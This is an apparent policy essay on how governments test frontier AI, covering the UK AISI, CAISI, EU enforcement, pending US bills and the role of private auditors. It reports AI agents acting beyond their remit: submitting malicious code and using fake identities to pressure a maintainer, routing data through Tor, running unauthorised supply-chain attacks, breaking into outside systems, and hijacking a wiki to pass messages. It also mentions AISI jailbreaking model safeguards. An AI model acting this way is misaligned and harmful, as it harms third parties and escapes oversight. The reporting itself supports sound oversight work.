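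On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 had failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that nobody was defending the network, so the result is less clear-cut than the headline suggests.

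AISI can still use Zero Energy to identify models weaker than these two, but can no longer use it to measure how much better the next one is. NIST can reuse its face photographs for years because new algorithms still have to match the same faces, whereas AISI has to keep paying skilled people to replace its ranges as models improve. If a government budgets for building an AI testing laboratory but not for replacing its tests, within a year or so those tests will no longer measure the leading models. AISI is trying to save money by predicting the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but it doesn't yet know how well that works.

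### The test that reached real people

AISI's hacking tests have already gone wrong once. In the summer of 2026, the institute gave agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters, which it is allowed to do as a "trusted testing partner". On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

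AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took outside the test against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 for two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert.

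The institute admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Staff had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough. AISI promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and planned a review by METR, an independent evaluation group. The security expert Bruce Schneier approved of the lessons it drew, telling Inside AI Policy that "this is a good group" (*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

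By September AISI had a safer way to study the same behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute used other AI models to simulate the whole environment, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 or GPT-5.5 had. According to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), it did so in 29.2 percent of simulations.

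### Who acts on the findings

AISI's influence is easiest to trace in the developers' own safety documents. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has a section on the institute's attacks on its safeguards, and the admission about GPT-5.6 followed in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has two sections on AISI's evaluations, one on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and one on monitorability (how easily people can detect misbehaviour). Anthropic has credited the institute too. These documents are good evidence that AISI finds problems the developers then fix, but poor evidence that it affects whether a model is released, since OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on sale even though AISI expected to break its safeguards again.

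The institute's link with the NCSC helps organisations use its work even if the companies change nothing. A hospital, for example, can install security updates faster. The two bodies have published joint advice for cyber defenders, and AISI's reports refer readers to the NCSC's security schemes. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result.

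Ministers also listen to AISI. On November 29, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote directly to Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The next day, his office published the letter on the government website and Burnham called for a G20 agreement on keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his appeal together with AISI's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations". CAISI's leaders have had no comparable public platform in 2026.

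### The case that AISI is dependent too

AISI is dependent on industry by the definition used here. It cannot judge an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Its most useful tests also need the developer to switch off the model's filters when AISI measures hacking skill, and to reveal how the filters work when AISI tests them. A company that disliked AISI's findings could limit what AISI discovers without refusing outright, by offering only the access an ordinary customer gets, a few days before launch.

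Some of its leaders come from the companies it tests. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Staff can also leave for the developers, which are the obvious next employers for someone who knows how to test a leading model. The developers pay several times what AISI can. A researcher who hopes to work for one of them has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the two never discuss a job.

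The government also wants things from the same companies. The October package that gave AISI its extra £120 million included a new AI laboratory for biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic are to support with free model use worth up to £200 million, about three years of AISI's budget. AISI has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind. A minister counting on these gifts might prefer an awkward report to come out a month later, and AISI's staff work in that minister's department.

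AISI's weakest point may be its control over publication. The agreements under which it tests unreleased models are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer can remove or delay a finding. OpenAI wrote the document that reported AISI's results on GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI published its own report on the unauthorised attacks 25 days after OpenAI's safety document came out. Careful work or a busy press office could explain the gap, but so could an agreement to let OpenAI publish first.

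AISI treats closeness to developers as an asset. It says that collaboration gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and lets it support the companies' safety decisions. The GPT-5.6 test supports this, since a tester without OpenAI's help would have understood the filters less well and might have needed longer to get past them. The government originally argued that a public body could evaluate models "independent of commercial pressures", because it sells nothing and approves nothing. A public tester also needs staff who understand the models. The FAA's trouble with the 737 MAX shows the risk when only the maker employs people who understand the product, and there are few places to learn about leading models except the companies that build them.

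AISI's publications are better evidence against capture than any of these arguments. It has named the models that attacked real people during its own botched test, and reported that OpenAI's newest model misbehaved more than the one before. But these findings did the developers little harm, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway and rivals had similar problems. Nobody outside AISI knows how it would handle a finding that might stop a launch.

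### The four questions under three prime ministers

AISI largely chooses what to test and has enough money to study several dangers at once, but ministers set the limits. The 2023 plan listed biased outputs and discrimination among the early priorities. When the Labour government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

AISI can obtain open-weight models freely. It recently found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, a smaller gap than for most of 2025. It needs the developer's consent to test other models, and its access is currently good. Zero Energy has so far covered only OpenAI's models, and AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

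The institute can check a maker's results, and the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks are as clear an example as any in the AI field. It can also report what it finds, at least within agreements that outsiders have not seen. It can warn but not act, though a proposed British AI law might change that.

The institute has survived a change of government, which OTA's history suggests is when such bodies are at risk. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and it has continued to receive money under Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister. De Zoete, now a director, was Sunak's adviser on AI, so the institute has supporters in both main parties.

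Every prime minister so far, however, has found AISI useful. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and Burnham has cited the danger of losing control of AI in his appeal to other countries. No government has come to power promising to cut AISI, the way the Republicans promised in 1994 to cut Congress's own spending, and no minister has publicly clashed with it over a result. No leading developer has withdrawn access after a bad report. If one did, AISI could not force it to restore access, and the government would have to choose between defending its testers and keeping the company's £200 million offer.

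## Is voluntary access enough?

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models only with the developer's consent. Some people think this hardly matters, because consent gets government testers deeper and earlier access than a legal order would. Others think that if companies can refuse testers, the testers will learn to avoid findings that might lose them access.

Those who favour consent can point to AISI's test of GPT-5.6, in which OpenAI let the testers watch its filters at work. An official drafting a formal demand might not have known to ask for this. A company under a legal order has reason to hand over only what the order lists, after its lawyers have reviewed it, and to contest any finding that might lead to a fine. Its engineers would probably also become more careful about what they wrote down.

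The argument against relying on consent is the problem the battery laboratory faced, which arises even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a testing body expects to examine five more models from one company, and its director thinks a blunt report would raise the chance of losing all five by 20 percentage points. On average, the body would then lose one future evaluation by being blunt. The director might sensibly decide that milder wording does more good, even if nobody at the company has complained. Over several years, the body's reports could drift toward whatever companies will tolerate, and outsiders would find this very hard to see. A legal right of access would remove most of the pressure to soften reports, because the company could not refuse the next request.

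Both effects could be real, so the dispute is about which is larger. The United States and the European Union have recently set up systems that differ on this point.

### The American framework

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing provisions cover only hacking ability. The NSA, the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had 60 days to design classified tests of what AI models can do in a cyberattack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. The three bodies had to consult NIST,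 CAISI's parent, about the design of the tests, but the order states no role for NIST in deciding which models are covered.

The same bodies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The public launch may come even later. In a draft from May, the requested period was 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

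Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but if a model has unexpected abilities, it is too short to build new tests as demanding as AISI's Zero Energy.

The final order does not allow its testing section to authorise a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for a new model, so a company that ignores the framework breaks no law. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but it is illegal for a company to sell a new drug without FDA approval.

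On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the work met its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the measurements the tests use or the date companies would start. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a developer agrees to when it takes part.

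Some of this secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a published list of tasks might help attackers. But the agencies running the hacking tests have published neither their methods nor each company's results. NIST publishes both, though it also keeps its face photographs secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly to the NSA's double role, in which the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The article also points out that the order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and proposes that NIST publish some. These criticisms are fair, and NIST's history supports them. Outsiders spotted the flaw in the NSA's random number generator because they could read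 the draft standard, but nobody outside the government can read the hacking tests.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the framework voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it sets up. Within weeks of the order, the government had blocked Mythos and Fable and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. American developers deciding whether to cooperate now know that officials can block their products by other means. That pressure may well produce access, but it makes the American record weak evidence of what companies do when they are free to refuse.

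### What the European Union can demand

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and has applied it in stages. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had legal duties. Those developing the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing such a model. Commission officials, unlike California's, should therefore know whom to question.

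The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains the articles that give it its powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with independent experts if it wishes, and demand access that can include source code |
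| 93 | Require the maker to comply or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the maker up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can use Article 92 when the documents it has received are not enough, or when its Scientific Panel of outside experts warns of a serious risk. These powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters, and refusing to answer a request is itself an offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

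The EU has postponed other parts of the act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI until as late as December 2027. Christoph confirms that this proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. Older models have a separate grace period, generally until August 2, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

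The Commission's position is still weaker than the FDA's. A company does not need its permission to release a model, so the Commission has to find a problem and then act on it, usually after the public has started using the product. Lawyers quoted in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also argue that the act's research exemption puts a laboratory's own pre-release testing beyond the Commission's powers. If they are right, the Commission's power to compel companies begins at about the time AISI's voluntary tests end.

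The European Commission's procedures lend some support to the view that compulsion turns testing into a legal contest. Rules for compulsory evaluations and fines entered into force on August 10. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they cover, among other things, how a company must provide access, how the Commission chooses experts, and how the company may reply in writing to preliminary findings. The Commission bases a company's access to the case file on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. These protections are reasonable for a company facing a billion-euro fine, but they take time. Under the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, and a leading AI model can be out of date by then.

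The Commission seems to know this, since it says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's safety practices with the company. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that in one important way "nothing changes in August". The Commission can also make a company's promises legally binding without finding that the company broke the law. So even the European system tries cooperation before issuing orders.

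### The first four months of enforcement

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not simple, and the makers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that there were more than 30 recipients. The Commission did not name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers had been left out because officials had already talked to them closely.

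The AI Office faced a harder case with OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office sent formal requests because it judged those documents insufficient.

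OpenAI also filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages. The takeover happened in the spring, and the act requires such reports "without undue delay". Regnier would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He said in general terms that such reports must be precise about what the company will do and are "not just a tick-box".

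As of early December 2026, no public report describes a fine or a compulsory model evaluation. As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has used its legal powers to obtain only answers and documents.

That may be because it has few people who could do more. The office had 145 staff in July, 34 of them in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Even if everyone on the safety team were an engineer, the team would be less than half the size of AISI's technical staff. The compliance team had about one person for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the EU's 2027 budget, and a think tank, Pour Demain, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

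The office can draw on outside experts. In June the European Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and it now has a lead scientific adviser for model testing. But outside experts with other jobs cannot easily attack the same safeguards again each time a company changes them, as AISI did with GPT-5.6.

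Christoph warned in May that the European system might produce paperwork that satisfies the law without helping anyone judge a model's safety. Four months are too few to conclude that this has happened. But there is a precedent in the European Medicines Agency, which has long relied on companies' own analyses, and so far the AI Office is closer to that agency than to the FDA.

### Pending laws in Washington and London

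The main American bill on the subject is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte, who also wrote the bill on CAISI. The bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety plan, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit.

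The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside assessment only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. A well-funded young company with a dangerous model and hardly any sales could escape this requirement. Each company covered would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by a new Commerce Department official, and give it unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It would have to estimate the good a model will do as well as the harm, which is a lot to ask of an inspector.

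A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of such a risk. If that rule had been in force in June, and officials had given this kind of danger as their reason for blocking Mythos and Fable, they would have had to put their finding in writing and defend it.

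The bill would make it much harder for the largest developers to refuse outside scrutiny, but it would give private verifiers the right to inspect them. CAISI would still need consent to test an unreleased model. The bill would also stop states from setting their own rules on audits and incident reports, and its drafters had New York's and California's laws in mind. A rival proposal from 2025 would go further on government testing by requiring developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing a model, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

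Neither bill looks close to passing, and both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Industry had already objected to the compulsory audits in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

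Britain is not about to legislate either, although a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Since his speech of November 30, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An agreement among governments would not by itself oblige any company to give AISI access to a model, so that access will stay voluntary for now.

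### Who has refused, and when

Anthropic's handling of Mythos in Europe is the clearest recent case of a developer delaying a government's access to a model. AISI already had access to Mythos, and the Commission wanted it too. In May OpenAI offered the Commission a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering. As of May 11, Anthropic had still not agreed to give the Commission access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). It had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and officials of the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

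Regnier responded that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports. In June, Anthropic agreed to grant access after months of requests from the Commission.

Those who favour legal power can point out that Anthropic gave way less than two months before it would have had to, and that when it was free to choose its testers, it chose the British one first. Those who favour consent can reply that Anthropic went first to the body with the most skilled staff, and that AISI got early access to a dangerous model without threatening anyone. AISI's expertise probably explains why it got access early, and the approaching legal requirement may explain why the Commission got access at all. Anthropic may also have needed time to arrange secure access to a model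 it was keeping from the public.

The documents the AI Office found insufficient are better evidence for compulsion. Developers have been generous when testers were helping them strengthen a safeguard before launch, but they seem to have been less forthcoming when officials wanted to know what had gone wrong and who was responsible. The AI Office has an interest in showing that its new powers were necessary, but its judgement fits what one would expect of any company facing a possible fine.

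Voluntary access worked slowly at first, when AISI struggled to get models before release. Since then, no leading developer has publicly withdrawn access from AISI or CAISI because of an unfavourable report. This offers limited reassurance, because neither body has published a finding that stopped a launch, and the companies have had little reason to retaliate. Milder responses, such as shortening the testing period or asking for a paragraph to be reworded, might never become public.

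On this evidence, voluntary access has produced better tests than compulsion, which has not yet produced any. But nobody has tried compulsion with a testing staff as strong as AISI's, and if reports were being softened, the public record could hardly confirm it.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be how a company responded after AISI published a result that delayed its launch by a month. If the company gave AISI the same access to its next model, the fear that testers must please developers would be much weaker. If it gave access later, or without the inside view of the safeguards that OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6, critics would have an example to support that fear.

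AISI and CAISI don't need to wait for that. For every model they test, they could publish the date they asked for access, the date they got it, which safeguards the developer switched off or explained, and whether the developer asked for changes to the report. This would not reveal how to misuse a model. A few years of these records would show whether access shrinks after unfavorable findings.

The other half of the test is up to the Commission. It could use Article 92 to evaluate a model that AISI had already examined by consent, and compare how long each evaluation took and what each found. The comparison would be fair only if the AI Office's testers were about as good as AISI's, which depends largely on who fills the 38 extra posts if the 2027 budget provides them.

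## Can private or contracted testers stand in for government staff?

The European AI Office and CAISI are both short of testers. A government in that position can try to hire more, or it can license or contract outsiders to do the testing. Supporters of outside testing doubt that governments can ever hire enough people. A private testing firm can pay more than a ministry and recruit faster.

Their opponents reply that a tester comes to serve the interests of whoever selects and pays it, even without a bribe. If three firms sell inspections and one keeps finding faults, its customers will move to the other two, and after some years most of the surviving inspectors will be those that find few faults. Europe's system for medical devices is a better guide to this problem than Boeing's ODA, because it uses separate firms, whereas Boeing employed its testers itself.

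### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

In the EU, private organisations, rather than a government agency like the FDA, certify breast implants and other medical devices. Each national government designates these organisations and notifies the European Commission of its choice, so they are called notified bodies. The maker of a risky device picks a notified body in any EU country and pays it to examine the design documents and the factory's quality system. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can then sell the device throughout the EU.

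In 1997, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, to assess its implants. PIP's file described implants filled with an approved medical silicone, but from about 2001 the company filled most of them with its own, much cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland checked the file and the quality system, and visited the factory eight times over about ten years. In a 2017 judgment on a German patient's claim, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that the certifier had announced every visit in advance and had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. Patients' lawyers argued that the purchase records would have revealed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of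 implants it sold.

Inspectors from the French government's medicines agency found the industrial gel when they visited the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. The certifier had no such tip. But the FDA had inspected the same factory in 2000, over PIP's saltwater implants, and its warning letter listed at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice.

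The usual estimate is that about 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received PIP implants, though some later estimates reach 400,000. A British expert group reported in 2012 that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no sign that the gel was toxic in the long term. In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

The claims against TÜV Rheinland lasted much longer. The certifier said that PIP had deceived it too. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that in 2015. France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that the certifier had been negligent. The German patient lost. The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although it had to act if it saw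 evidence that a device might break the rules. The most worrying part of the case for anyone designing a licensing system is that, on the court's reading, a certifier could do everything the law routinely required and still miss a fraud that ran for nine years.

The sceptics have evidence beyond one fraud. In 2012 reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant, similar in design to one that had already failed in patients, and found notified bodies willing to consider certifying it.

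### Fewer certifiers, longer queues

The EU responded in 2013 by sending joint teams, from the Commission and other member states, to check the notified bodies that each government designated. It also recommended surprise visits to device makers. Within a few years, the number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60. A 2017 regulation made every remaining body apply again under stricter rules, which also require a surprise visit to each maker at least once every five years. Only about 20 bodies had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021.

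Some of the missing bodies had merged or left by choice, and the number later recovered to around 50. But the shortage was serious enough that makers could not renew their certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The reform therefore weakens the main argument for private testers, which is that there are plenty of them. Many certifiers dropped out when governments checked their competence, and those that remained could not keep up with the work. The reform also left makers choosing and paying their own certifiers.

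### What changed in Gujarat when the plants stopped choosing

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested that last arrangement in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly picked about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and changed the auditors' terms there.

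| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price the two agreed | A central fund, at a flat rate above the usual price |
| Who rechecked | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers, for a fifth of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Engineers sent by the researchers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors on the new terms were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

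Some audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new system but kept misreporting under the old one, so differences in quality between firms can't explain the result. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment is the best evidence on the dispute, and it partly supports both sides. Private auditors can do honest work, but most of those the plants chose and paid did not. The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from random assignment, the rechecks or the higher fee. The rechecks also worked because two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get roughly the same figure, so they may work less well for tests that are harder to repeat. Somebody had to employ those engineers, so Gujarat still needed some public skill, though less than if it had audited every plant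 itself.

### Contractors who may work for only one side

American defence agencies deal with the conflict of interest by restricting whom the tester may work for. In the 1950s the Air Force relied on a company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the technical work on its ballistic missile programme. Other manufacturers objected that a firm with access to their designs might compete with them, and a House committee recommended using a non-profit organisation instead. The non-profit Aerospace Corporation opened in 1960, and its engineers check the work of the companies that build military rockets and satellites.

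Aerospace runs a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately run body that works for a US agency under special rules. A sponsoring agreement sets out the center's purpose and whether it may accept work from anyone else. The agreement lasts up to five years before the agency must review it. The center may not compete with companies for ordinary federal contracts. In return, it gets long-term work without bidding and can see government and company data that a normal contractor could not. The government reimburses its costs and usually adds a fee. For the defence centers, Congress limits the number of staff-years the Pentagon can buy.

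The Air Force's experience in the 1990s suggests that independent checks are worth having. To save money, it reduced Aerospace's role in launches and relied more on the builders. Between August 1998 and April 1999, three Titan IV missions failed. One left a communications satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had misplaced a decimal point in the flight software and nobody caught it. The Air Force restored independent checks after a review recommended it, and failures became rare, though it made other changes at the same time.

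Critics mostly complain about cost. A center that never bids has little reason to keep its prices down, and consulting firms say they could do much of the work for less. In 1995 GAO questioned how Aerospace and MITRE, which runs several of the centers, spent the fees they received on top of their costs. The Office of Technology Assessment's June 1995 history of the defence centers shows that Congress raised similar complaints as early as the 1960s.

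The other criticism is that a center depends on the agency that sponsors it, so it has good reason to please that agency even though it has no developer to please. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal contract to run the CVE list, the catalogue that security staff worldwide use to identify software flaws, would lapse the next day. The government extended the contract at the last moment.

### Licensed auditors for AI

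The main American proposal for AI follows the European model more than the defence one. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain an "independent verification organization" within a year, and again every six months. CAISI would license these organizations, which would judge whether the developer's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and send their reports to CAISI.

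The sponsors favour private organisations for their speed. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same technology as the developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broader trend towards independent auditors as a compromise between company self-assessment and government review. Illinois legislators passed a bill this year that requires outside audits without licensing the auditors, and Virginia ordered a study of the licensing model.

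Some of the draft's terms are much better than the ones TÜV Rheinland worked under. The auditor could ask for access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including the equivalent of PIP's purchase records, and would have to list any limits on its access in its report. The auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI if new information overturned an earlier favourable finding. CAISI could order an extra audit to reproduce a result, similar to the rechecks in Gujarat. An auditor could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

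But the developer would choose the auditor. The draft requires applicants to show independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding, and leaves CAISI to write the detailed conflict-of-interest rules. A firm that owns no shares in any developer and employs none of their former staff can meet a test like that and still earn nearly all its income from five or six developers, any of which can replace it.

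The draft also largely removes the threat of lawsuits that TÜV Rheinland faced for a decade. If a model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue the auditor that had passed it, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. One argument for this protection is that few firms would take on work in which a single mistake could bankrupt them, and perhaps none could insure it. But losing the licence would then be the main penalty for carelessness, so the system would depend on CAISI to detect it. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, several times its current funding. The public could do little to help, because the draft exempts the audit reports from freedom of information requests.

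The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. The bill moves the licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the many duties that one official would have, including writing the rules on auditors' funding and conflicts of interest. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill adds a yearly GAO report on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry. It also requires developers to publish a redacted version of a separate yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans.

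On September 15 Chris Lehane of OpenAI endorsed the bill's outside audits, the first time the company had supported such a federal requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The endorsement is weak evidence of either sincerity or calculation, since a company that expects some regulation would probably rather hire its inspector than be assigned one. Germer's *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) draws on financial auditing to argue that oversight will start too late unless developers keep records as events happen and the verifiers are truly independent.

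### The defence model applied to AI

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department name existing federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors, among them MITRE's security center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on developers for income and gain nothing from a model's test result. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

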